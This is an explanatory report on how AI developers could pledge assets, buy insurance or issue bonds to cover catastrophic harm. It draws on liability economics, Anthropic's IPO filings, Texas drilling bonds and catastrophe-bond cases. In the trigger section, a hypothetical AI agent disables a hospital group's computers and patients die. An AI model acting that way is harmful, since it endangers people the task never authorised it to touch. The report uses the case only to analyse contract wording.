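# Financial Pre-Commitments by AI Developers to Cover Catastrophic Harm

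## What a financial pre-commitment is and why large AI claims might go unpaid

A financial pre-commitment by an AI developer is a binding promise, made before any harm occurs, to give up specified assets or let them change form if a defined event happens. The reason to want one is that a developer may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. If a developer's system caused a disaster and the courts awarded the victims $200 billion, but the developer could pay only $50 billion, the victims would recover 25 cents on the dollar. They, or a government that stepped in, would bear the other $150 billion.

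Lawyers call such a developer judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages for which it is liable. This depends on the size of the claim relative to the developer's assets, so even a wealthy company can be judgment-proof if the claim is large enough. The same developer could pay a $5 billion claim ten times over.

The claims that do outrun a large company's assets come from tail risk, the small chance of a very large loss. Suppose the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any given year. Its expected loss (probability multiplied by size) is then $200 million a year, which a large developer could pay out of revenue. But nobody ever sends it a bill for the average. In most years it owes nothing, in a very rare year it owes $200 billion, and a balance sheet that looks ample in the ordinary years is poor evidence about the rare one. (Of the $200 million, the developer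 itself stands to bear only $50 million, which also weakens its reason to take care.)

The trigger is the event that releases the assets. Under forfeiture, the developer loses the assets outright once the trigger is met. For example, it might place $20 billion with a trustee, who pays the money to victims if the trigger is met. Under conversion, a financial claim changes form or owner. For example, a lender might hold $20 billion of the developer's debt that turns into shares when the trigger is met. The lender then has no right to repayment, so victims face one fewer creditor competing for the developer's cash. This kind of conversion brings in no new money, unlike catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose principal when a defined disaster occurs.

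Being liable, being able to pay, and having money reserved for payment are different things, though people who discuss AI liability often confuse them. A developer is liable when it owes damages under the law. It is able to pay if its assets cover the damages and its other debts when the damages fall due. It has money reserved only if someone has set assets aside where neither its managers nor its other creditors can reach them.

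In the hypothetical case, the $200 billion award establishes the developer's liability, but the developer has only $50 billion to pay it, and the victims may not get even that. Suppose the developer also owes its suppliers $150 billion for contracts it can no longer honour. In an American bankruptcy, people with damages claims generally rank as unsecured creditors, level with those suppliers and behind any lender who holds collateral. If there is no such lender, the $50 billion is divided among $350 billion of claims. Each creditor gets about 14 cents on the dollar, and the victims receive $28.6 billion. If the developer had put the $50 billion beyond other creditors' reach beforehand, the victims would have received all of it. The developer would have been no richer, so the extra $21.4 billion would have come from the suppliers' share. Suppliers who foresaw this would presumably have asked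 for better terms at the start.

Whether a developer is liable depends on the standard a court applies. Under negligence, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. That could be hard to show when a model behaves in a way nobody foresaw and the industry has few settled practices to measure the developer against. Under strict liability, the developer owes damages for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts have long applied this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. If courts moved from negligence to strict liability, developers would owe damages in more cases, but the money available to pay them would not increase.

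American AI developers may also be more exposed to liability than earlier technology companies. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal law, largely protects web portals and social-media companies from liability for what others post. It may protect AI companies less because they contribute materially to the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report described in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article from autumn 2026 carried by Hindustan Times.

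### The insurance a developer can buy

A company that wants to promise more money than it has usually buys insurance. The insurer charges a premium and pays claims up to a limit, and these limits are low for AI developers.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. That is 0.15 percent of the $200 billion in the made-up case, and a fifth of the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was then funding partly from its own resources. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises the Financial Times report, insurers had grown wary of very large awards against young technology firms.

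According to a newspaper's sources, OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance that would draw on the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. A company can self-insure by locking money away for future claims, sometimes in its own insurance subsidiary, or by planning to pay claims from its general account, which leaves no money reserved for them. The sources did not describe a binding promise, and OpenAI may have changed its cover in the year since.

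A year later the specialist market was still small. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. A developer would need 4,000 such policies to cover $200 billion. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells that much. Insurers specialising in AI estimate that the biggest developers are accumulating liabilities of tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars, though these insurers sell AI cover and have a commercial reason to describe the exposure as vast. Lewin-Smith's remark is harder to discount, because he is describing demand that his own industry cannot meet. Nick Studer, who heads the insurance brokerage arm of Marsh,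 agreed that there is too little capacity but said that this is changing.

Developers also hold standard corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, which may cover some AI losses. Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes losses from AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers now carry is silent. A company relying on silent cover learns whether it is insured only when it makes a claim, perhaps after a dispute.

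Insurers are preparing to add AI exclusions to policies that don't currently mention AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms used by much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more, including for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. This number overstates how much cover has been lost, because insurers may not use the exclusions they file. The same article calls the rollout so far limited. Brokers are also resisting the exclusions. Marsh wrote to leading insurers that AI exclusions would increase disputes, and said it would steer clients away from insurers that impose them.

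The wording of insurance exclusions can matter as much as their number. Some exclude claims "for" a particular loss, while others exclude claims "arising out of" AI-generated output, which a court could read to include losses only incidentally linked to AI. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies written specifically for AI cover only a model the buyer has declared, used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the buyer cannot explain. A frontier developer, one that trains the most capable general-purpose models, would have trouble meeting either condition. Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control any given output of a model.

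*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, helps explain why the limits are so low. RAND researchers examined AI incidents, US lawsuits, enacted state laws and the policy forms that licensed insurers file with state regulators. Misinformation dominated the incidents, and intellectual property claims dominated the lawsuits. That record gives insurers little help in pricing a $200 billion loss. To this extent, catastrophic AI harm is an unpriced risk, meaning that no market quotes a price for it based on a loss record or an accepted model.

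The researchers also identified five mechanisms through which AI could produce accumulation losses, in which one cause leads to claims on many policies at once. An insurer with a thousand business customers may think it holds a thousand separate risks, but if they all use the same model, a fault in it can lead to claims from all of them in the same week. Insurers normally rely on only a few customers having a bad year at the same time. When they can't, they have to keep each policy small enough that they could survive paying all of them together. This probably explains much of the caution over limits, and better data on individual incidents would only partly relieve it.

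Anthropic gave prospective shareholders a similar warning in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before its first public sale of shares. It wrote that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It added that it might be unable to buy cover for certain AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, and could face significant uninsured losses, according to an article in the National Law Review.

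A company has reason to put such warnings in a prospectus whether or not it thinks the danger is likely, since investors who were warned have a weaker complaint later. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in such filings. The passage on insurance deserves more weight than most of the listed risks because the brokers and insurers who would profit from selling the cover describe the same gap.

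### Anthropic's cash and what it has promised to others

Because there is so little insurance, a victim would have to seek payment mainly from the developer's own assets. The prospectus and its amendments let readers compare one developer's money with its obligations.

The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. Together these total $131.7 billion. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) gives a figure of about $132 billion for the end of September, but this is so close to the June total that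 it may be the same number with a later date.

Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for the share sale on 17 November and set a price of $83 a share the next day. The sale came to more than $107 billion, including $26 billion of shares for technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). About $2 billion of this goes to the founders, who sold some of their own shares, so Anthropic receives roughly $105 billion before fees. With its June holdings, Anthropic would have about $237 billion, ignoring whatever it earned or spent in between.

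On those figures, Anthropic could for now pay the $200 billion in the hypothetical case. But it said the offering would fund general corporate purposes, including investment in computing and infrastructure, and it has already promised suppliers several times what it holds.

Published totals for those promises vary widely, mostly because reporters worked from different drafts. The public filing of 26 October left the total out. Reuters, using an earlier confidential draft, had reported at least $518 billion over a decade, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion by adding firm commitments to spending that might never happen, as International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains. Anthropic then gave its own total in an amendment of 2 November, analysed in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), and a slightly higher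 one in an amendment of 10 November, reported in International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*.

| Amount | What it counts | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade | Reuters, 29 September, from a confidential draft |
| Up to $807 billion | Firm commitments and potential spending together | MarketWatch estimate, 26 October |
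| $320.0 billion | Obligations in the prospectus's own table, of which $313.8 billion are purchase commitments | Amendment of 2 November (National Law Review) |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and lease agreements, including the $320.0 billion | Amendment of 2 November (National Law Review) |
| About $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and lease agreements, updated | Amendment of 10 November (International Business Times) |
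| $150–175 billion | Arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, outside the totals above | Amendment of 2 November (National Law Review) |

Anthropic's payment commitments total about $900 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "substantially all" of this is for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due within 12 months of 30 September 2026. More than $450 billion is due by 2030 and a further $450 billion by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

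These sums are not ordinary debts, because Anthropic will mostly pay as suppliers deliver and expects to earn revenue from the computing it buys. If it broke the contracts, a supplier that could rent the same machines to someone else could usually claim only part of the full price. Still, Anthropic has limited freedom to stop paying in a crisis. Reuters reported that about 80 percent of the $518 billion was non-cancellable, or payable regardless of use. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone commit Anthropic to about $250 billion on such terms, according to Wall Street Journal figures that the blog thezvi quotes.

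Anthropic's ability to pay a large claim depends heavily on when the claim arrives. Understanding AI estimates that the company needs annual revenue to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending on computing. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in about $17 billion. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in a podcast in February that a developer that bought enough computing to support $1 trillion of revenue but earned $800 billion would go bankrupt, and that no hedge could prevent it. He was talking about an ordinary business mistake, but a catastrophe could cause the same shortfall, since customers might leave and a government might order the model offline. The company would then owe damages while its revenue was falling and it still had to pay for its supply contracts.

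Anthropic's valuation of around $1.5 trillion does not cover the shortfall either, because it reflects what investors paid for shares before any catastrophe. The company could issue new shares to pay victims, but only at the price buyers would offer afterwards, which could be lower.

Anthropic has promised money toward some costs it imposes on outsiders. International Business Times reports that in February 2026 the company said it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. Where new generation was unavailable, it said it would work with utilities to estimate and cover the effect of its demand on electricity prices. These are foreseeable business costs that an engineer can estimate before construction begins. A promise to pay for a catastrophe would have to specify the triggering event and the sum with far less information, and keep the assets out of reach of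 suppliers whose contracts run to 2045.

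## Deciding what the money is meant to do

A developer that locks away $20 billion in case of a disaster might want to make sure that victims get paid, to give itself a stronger reason to be careful, or to show outsiders that it believes its own safety claims. One pledge can serve all three aims, but it could easily serve only one.

Victims need the money to be available, whether it comes from the developer, an insurer, a government or outside investors. But using other people's money creates moral hazard, which means that the developer takes less care because someone else bears the loss. A pledge can make the developer more careful only if a disaster would cost the developer more with the pledge than without it. A pledge is evidence of safety only if a dangerous developer would have been unwilling to make it.

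### How much a developer needs to lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) provides the standard model of how limited assets affect the care people take to avoid accidents. A person with $30,000 who is liable for $100,000 of damage can lose only the $30,000, so he has no more reason to prevent that accident than to prevent one that does $30,000 of damage.

In the model, someone who might cause an accident chooses how much to spend on care, x. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The accident does harm h, and the person has assets y. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h. But under strict liability, a person who is neutral about risk and owns less than h will minimise x + p(x)y instead. He spends too little on care because he counts only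 the assets he could lose, not the full harm. If his assets are a tenth of the harm, he will spend a dollar on care only when it prevents at least $10 of expected harm.

Suppose a developer's systems have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and that precautions costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. The precautions would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year (half a percent of $500 billion), so for society they are well worth the cost. But if the developer has only $50 billion to lose, the precautions would save it $0.25 billion a year, so it doesn't take them. It would need to have $200 billion at stake for the precautions to break even.

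The same developer may also release a system that it shouldn't release at all. Without precautions, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer expects to lose only $0.5 billion. If the system earned $2 billion a year, the developer would go ahead, even though the precautions and the remaining risk would together cost $3.5 billion. (This treats the developer's earnings as the whole benefit to society, which is probably too low.)

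Precautions that make a disaster smaller give the developer even less to gain. If spending the $1 billion halved the harm to $250 billion and left its probability alone, society would again save $2.5 billion a year, but the developer would still lose its full $50 billion in a disaster, so it would save nothing. It would need $350 billion at stake for the precaution to be worth its cost. Some AI precautions, such as being able to shut a system down quickly, work mostly in this way, by limiting the damage from a failure that has already begun. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied this kind of care and found that the best policy could be to ban people from the activity if they cannot pay for the harm.

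A negligence rule requires a smaller stake, because a developer that takes due care owes nothing. If courts treated the $1 billion of precautions as due care, taking them would eliminate the developer's expected loss, which is 1 percent of its assets, so a stake of $100 billion would be enough. But this works only if the developer expects courts to demand those precautions, which is doubtful.

The $50 billion in the example has to include everything the owners would lose if damages bankrupted the developer, which means the value of its future business as well as its cash. Anthropic's valuation of around $1.5 trillion is several times the $200 billion in the example, so its owners already have a strong reason to want the precautions. The case for raising the stake is stronger for a developer with little cash and a falling valuation, perhaps because its competitors are building better models.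 It is also stronger for harms in the trillions, some of which would exceed any stake a developer could offer.

### Which pledges raise the stake

Suppose the developer with $50 billion to lose puts $20 billion of it in trust for victims. The victims are better off, because they no longer have to share that money with suppliers and lenders. But the developer loses $50 billion in a disaster with or without the trust, so the precautions still save it only $0.25 billion a year. The pledge protects compensation and adds no deterrence. (Lenders who now rank behind the victims might charge a careless developer more, but only if they can tell that it is careless.)

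A pledge adds deterrence only if it covers assets that claimants could not otherwise have reached, or that the developer would have spent before the disaster. Claimants usually cannot reach a parent company's assets, because a subsidiary's creditors can normally claim only what the subsidiary owns. They also cannot reach the developer's own money if they lose in court, so a developer that expects to win half of such cases behaves as though it had half as much at stake. A pledge that pays out when the disaster happens, without a finding of liability, would put the full amount pledged at stake.

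AI developers spend heavily on rented computing, which leaves claimants nothing to seize. If a pledge stops a developer from spending $20 billion this way, the developer has up to $20 billion more to lose later. The increase is smaller if the spending would have built a valuable business, since the owners would have feared losing that too.

A payment that the developer never gets back weakens its incentive to be careful. If a developer with $50 billion permanently hands over $20 billion, it has only $30 billion left to lose. If the money is meant to encourage care, the developer should get its deposit back when the commitment ends without a disaster.

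| What the developer gives or pledges ($20 billion each time) | Loss in a disaster without the pledge | Loss with it | Yearly saving from the precautions, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash that claimants could reach anyway | $50 billion | $50 billion | $0.25 billion, unchanged |
| Cash that it would have spent on rented computing | $30 billion | $50 billion | $0.15 billion, then $0.25 billion |
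| A parent company's assets, otherwise out of reach | $50 billion | $70 billion | $0.25 billion, then $0.35 billion |
| A payment that it never gets back | $50 billion | $30 billion | $0.25 billion, then $0.15 billion |

None of these pledges is close to the $200 billion that would make the precautions worthwhile to the developer. A pledge can increase what a developer stands to lose and still be too small to change what it does.

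### Requiring assets or requiring insurance

A government could require developers to own a minimum amount of assets or buy a minimum amount of insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares these policies for cases where the government can see what people own but not how careful they are.

A minimum-asset rule keeps out the people who own least and would therefore take the least care. It also keeps out some people whose activity would be worth its risks, so the best minimum in Shavell's model is lower than the full harm. The rule doesn't change the behaviour of anyone who already owns enough, but owners who put in more money to qualify then have more to lose.

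Insurance can change behaviour because the premium can vary with the risk. An uninsured person with $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so he bears more of the expected cost of the harm. If the insurer can see how careful he is, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point lowers his premium by $500, compared with a saving of only $100 without insurance.

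If an insurer can't observe how much care a policyholder takes, the premium doesn't depend on it, and he takes less care than he would uninsured. One reason is that the policy may cover losses he would otherwise have paid himself. Even if a disaster would ruin him with or without insurance, paying the premium leaves him with less to lose. For example, someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has $170,000 left at risk. In the 1986 model, people who must buy full cover from insurers that can't observe their care take none. Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement beats the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care. When they can't, either may do better.

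These rules are most useful when the victims are outsiders. Customers who know about a danger can refuse to pay as much for the product, which rewards safer firms, but people with no connection to an AI developer can't influence it this way.

Shavell also thinks better incentives are a stronger justification for such rules than compensation, because lawsuits are an expensive way to get money to victims. He cites a survey in which victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid. Victims might also get compensation from their own insurance or a public fund, neither of which would make the developer more careful. This is a good argument for using a developer's own money mainly as an incentive to take care, provided someone has arranged the other compensation. Victims' own insurers might have excluded losses from an AI catastrophe too.

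### What happened when Texas required bonds

In 2001 Texas passed a law that required oil and gas producers to buy private surety bonds to cover damages beyond their own assets, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay if the company does not, with a right to recover the money from the company. A driller that causes damage therefore still stands to lose its own assets, which gives it a reason to take care. The bond's price depended on the driller's ability to pay for environmental damage and on its safety record.

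*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the state's records to measure the effects. From March 2002, each company needed a bond when it next renewed its annual operating licence, so a company due in February could drill eleven months longer without a bond than a similar company due in March. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and companies couldn't change them.

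Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that roughly 10 percent of companies left the industry at each renewal before the bond requirement, which raised this rate by about five percentage points. The yearly exit rate rose from 16.5 to 28.3 percent among the smallest fifth of companies, but only from 7.0 to 7.1 percent among the largest fifth. Output at the smaller companies fell by about 5 percent, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

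Companies that left also abandoned fewer wells. Before the change, they left about 8 "orphan" wells, which have no solvent owner to plug them, for every 100 leases they had operated. Afterwards the figure was about 2.5, and the monthly total fell from about 16 wells to three. Violations of state rules fell by about 23 percent. Small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations of the water protection rules, while large drillers showed no meaningful change. These drops come from comparing earlier years with later ones, so other changes in the industry could account for part of them. The output estimate is more reliable because it compares companies with and without bonds in the same months.

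Part of the improvement came from the worst drillers leaving the industry, and the rest came from better practices. Both changes support Shavell's claim that firms with little to lose impose too much risk on others.

The bonds did much less to guarantee that there would be money for the clean-up. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* puts the cost of plugging and cleaning up wells in Texas at $37.9 billion, but the state holds only $565 million in bonds, less than 2 percent of that. Solvent companies will presumably plug many of the wells themselves, so the state's eventual shortfall should be smaller than the difference between those figures. Bonds that cover so little of the cost can still make drillers more careful, probably because drillers cannot drill without a bond and those with bad records struggle to find one they can afford.

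Companies can also pass a risk to someone with less to lose. Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman studied transfers of oil and gas wells in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, and found that large companies transfer low-value wells to smaller, less profitable ones, and that these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk (Ford School of Public Policy, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, 2026). NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging a well at $20,000 to $180,000, which a company with few assets may never pay. An AI developer could similarly put its riskiest system in a thinly funded subsidiary, so a pledge should bind whichever company in the group holds the assets.

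Texas had more than 8,000 oil producers, and four fifths of them took in less than about $1.05 million a year. Bond sellers could compare their records to see which had spilled oil or abandoned wells. Frontier AI developers are few, and none has a record of catastrophes that a bond seller could use to estimate its risk.

### Whether insurers can make AI developers careful

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent than the Texas bonds. In 2012 American officials hoped that cyber insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, then charge lower premiums to companies that adopted them, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that insurers never did this.

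Most insurers instead priced cover by a company's revenue and industry. They sent applicants long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second check besides the password) and still have old accounts without it. Thorough inspections are expensive, and an insurer competing for customers in a fast-growing market has little reason to pay for them. Insurers also lacked data, because companies did not disclose many attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

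In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, and conclude that governments should require audits, tests and incident reports in advance. California took a step in this direction in September 2025 with a law that makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards. The law caps penalties at $1 million, they note, so the fines add almost nothing to what a large developer has at stake.

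Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a different account of cyber insurance, crediting nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes required it, but say the insurers struggled to check whether customers had set it up properly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says AI insurers have the same problem, because they can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed controls exist. Shavell's model predicts that insurance will make people less careful when insurers can't observe their precautions.

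Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more hopeful, but thinks insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that their cover creates. Insurers can leave the policyholder with part of each loss, tie the premium to the risk, inspect the policyholder, refuse cover, or pay for safety research. They have the most room to reduce harm when policyholders face little other pressure to be careful. Trout thinks this is true of AI catastrophes that harm people other than developers' customers, because developers are racing for market share and any developer that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals.

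Even so, Trout doesn't expect an ordinary insurance market to deliver the improvement. Trout proposes a law that would lead to a single specialised insurer covering a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, which is owned by its customers. A developer could not satisfy the law with a pure captive, an insurer it owns that covers only its own risks.

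This design addresses some of the problems Schwarcz and Wolff found in cyber insurance. A sole insurer can't lose customers to a cheaper rival that skips inspections. With few customers and enormous possible losses, it could also justify the expense of inspecting each one closely. In a mutual, every developer would lose money if another caused a disaster, so each would want the insurer to inspect the others.

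Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, published by the Institute for Law & AI, an AIUC author leaves open whether outside checks on AI will become box-ticking.

It is unclear whether any insurer, even a monopoly with good reason to find out, could measure how careful a frontier developer is. Inspectors could probably check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and restricted access to its models. They would find it much harder to estimate how much these measures reduce the chance of a $500 billion disaster. An insurer could therefore turn away plainly careless developers, but its discounts for better safety would be partly guesswork.

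Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that a company that never expects to pay damages has no reason to buy cover, and that if the law forced it to, the premium would no longer reflect the harm the company might cause. A pledge that pays out without a court judgment could supply some of the missing liability.

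### When a voluntary pledge is evidence of safety

Companies already make promises about smaller AI risks to win customers. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims over its AI tools, and within months other companies, including OpenAI and Adobe, offered similar protection. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist call such a promise a credible signal of a product's quality. But once every rival makes the same promise, customers can no longer use it to judge which product is better.

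Outsiders can use a pledge to tell safe developers from dangerous ones if it is worth making only for the safe ones. Suppose a safe developer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year and a dangerous one has a 1 percent chance. Each considers pledging $20 billion that claimants could not otherwise reach. The expected cost is $20 million a year for the safe developer and $200 million for the dangerous one. If a reputation for safety brings in $100 million a year, only the safe developer will make the pledge.

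If the reputation is worth $500 million a year, both developers will pledge and outsiders won't be able to tell them apart. Only the safe developer would pledge $100 billion, since that would cost it $100 million a year and the dangerous one $1 billion. A developer that will collapse without its next round of funding may value the reputation so highly that no pledge it could afford would deter it.

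All of this assumes the pledge increases what the developer would lose in a disaster. If claimants would have taken the $20 billion anyway, a reckless developer gives up nothing extra by pledging it. A pledge that adds no deterrence is therefore also poor evidence of safety.

Overconfidence is harder to design around. A developer that believes its yearly risk is 0.1 percent, when it is really 1 percent, will expect the pledge to cost $20 million a year and will gladly make it. The pledge is then evidence that its managers are sincere, but not that their risk estimate is right. Trout lists overconfident founders among the AI industry's problems, and the most confident founders are also the most likely to pledge. They would learn slowly from experience, since a developer with a 1 percent yearly risk has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster. Copyright claims, by contrast,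 arrive often enough for a company to learn what its promise costs.

Locking up cash is expensive for safe and dangerous developers alike. If $20 billion would earn five percentage points more in the business than in a trust, the developer gives up $1 billion a year, while the difference in risk between the two developers is worth only $180 million. A rich developer might then make a pledge that a safer but poorer rival could not afford, and outsiders would learn more about its wealth than about the safety of its systems. A pledge of shares, or of payments due only after a disaster, would tie up less cash.

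## Defining the harm that releases the money

The contract has to specify what releases the money a developer pledges. A promise to pay "if our AI causes a catastrophe" would lead to years of legal disputes over its wording. A workable trigger defines which harms count, how large the harm must be, what the developer's model must have contributed, when the harm must happen, and who decides whether these conditions are met.

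Suppose an AI agent disables the computers of a hospital group, and 60 patients die over the following month. The developer has placed $20 billion with a trustee, who must pay it to victims if the developer's model causes more than 50 deaths. The developer can keep the money by showing that ten of the patients would have died anyway, since that leaves exactly 50. News reports differed on this kind of wording when Anthropic drafted a federal AI bill in 2026. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* gave the bill's threshold as "at least 50" people, while CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gave it as "more than 50". With exactly 50 deaths, the trustee would pay the $20 billion only under the first wording.

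A sliding scale reduces the amount of money at stake in these arguments. If the trustee paid $200 million for each death, up to 100 deaths, the dispute over ten patients would be worth $2 billion.

The contract also has to account for other causes of the harm. The hospital may have ignored a security update, and a criminal may have given the agent its instructions. If the model must be the sole cause, the trustee will almost never pay. If any contribution is enough, the developer could lose $20 billion because the criminal used its model to translate a ransom note. California and New York use a middle standard in their AI laws, under which the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm. A pledge could use the same standard, though someone would still have to judge which contributions are material.

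Some harms are discovered long after they happen, so the contract needs a deadline for claims as well as a period in which the harm must occur. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states known as the ARCH Act, gives victims six years to bring a claim, starting when they discovered the injury or should have. A pledge with that rule would have no fixed end, so the developer could never be sure of getting its deposit back. A final date, such as six years after the developer withdraws the model, would solve this but exclude any harm discovered later.

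The developer shouldn't choose who decides whether a harm releases the money, at least not after the event. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) warns of a similar problem, that developers might shop around for the most lenient safety evaluator. It suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning highly rated ones at random. Both ideas would also work for the people who decide whether to release the money.

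### Courts, measurements and industry totals

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, compares three kinds of trigger for payment: damages awarded by a court, an objectively measurable event, and total AI losses across the industry. It describes court awards as accurate but slow. Measured events allow faster payment, but only if some measurement reliably indicates a catastrophe.

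| Trigger | Speed | Accuracy | Room for manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court-awarded damages | Usually years | High, because the court examines both the harm and its cause | The developer can prolong the case or settle before judgment |
| Measured physical event | Days or weeks if the data are public | Depends on how closely the measurement follows the harm | Small if an outsider takes the measurement, large if it comes from the developer's logs |
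| Industry-wide loss total | Months or years, while insurers and others add up losses | Can be good on the size of the loss, but does not identify who caused it | Small for any one developer, but companies can dispute which losses AI caused |

If the commitment is triggered by a court judgment, a developer could avoid triggering it by paying the victims enough to drop the case. The contract should therefore treat a large settlement like a judgment.

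An industry total avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but AI Frontiers warns that sharing the cost could weaken each developer's reason to be careful. The effect depends on how the contract divides the cost. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster, and one of them can halve its own risk. If only the responsible developer loses its $20 billion, the precaution cuts that developer's expected loss by $100 million a year. If all five lose $20 billion each whenever any of them causes a disaster, the reduction is about $96 million. If they split a single $20 billion payment equally, it is only about $19 million. Full forfeiture by everyone therefore preserves most of the incentive, although careful developers might refuse to sign a contract that makes them pay for a reckless rival.

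### Two bonds that show what can go wrong

A trigger based on a measurement has basis risk, the chance that it pays when there is no harm or fails to pay when there is. Two World Bank programmes show how much this risk depends on the terms.

In the summer of 2017, the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged $105 million of similar cover through swaps, to provide money to poor countries during an outbreak. Investors earned 6.5 percentage points a year above a benchmark interest rate on the safer $225 million class of bonds and 11.1 points on the riskier $95 million class. The bonds ran until July 2020.

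For a coronavirus, the outbreak had to last at least 12 weeks, kill enough people, spread to a second country with at least 20 deaths there, and still be growing fast enough in the countries covered. Covid-19 deaths passed 2,500, the highest threshold, in late February 2020. The outside firm checking the conditions did not confirm that all of them had been met until mid-April, when the virus had killed about 150,000 people worldwide. The programme then paid $195.84 million, divided among 64 countries.

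The same bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018. The outbreak killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds required 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people died in neighbouring Uganda.

Jamaica's bond had a simpler trigger. The World Bank issued it in 2024 to provide up to $150 million of cover over four hurricane seasons. The payout depended on a storm's central air pressure as it crossed marked areas around the island, with lower pressure indicating a stronger storm. Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a category 5 storm, and on 7 November the World Bank announced that the country would receive the full $150 million. The trigger worked as intended, but the payout was less than 2 percent of the estimated $8.8 billion of physical damage because Jamaica had bought only $150 million of cover.

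Hurricane Beryl damaged Jamaica in July 2024, but the bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure did not fall low enough in the areas the bond specified.

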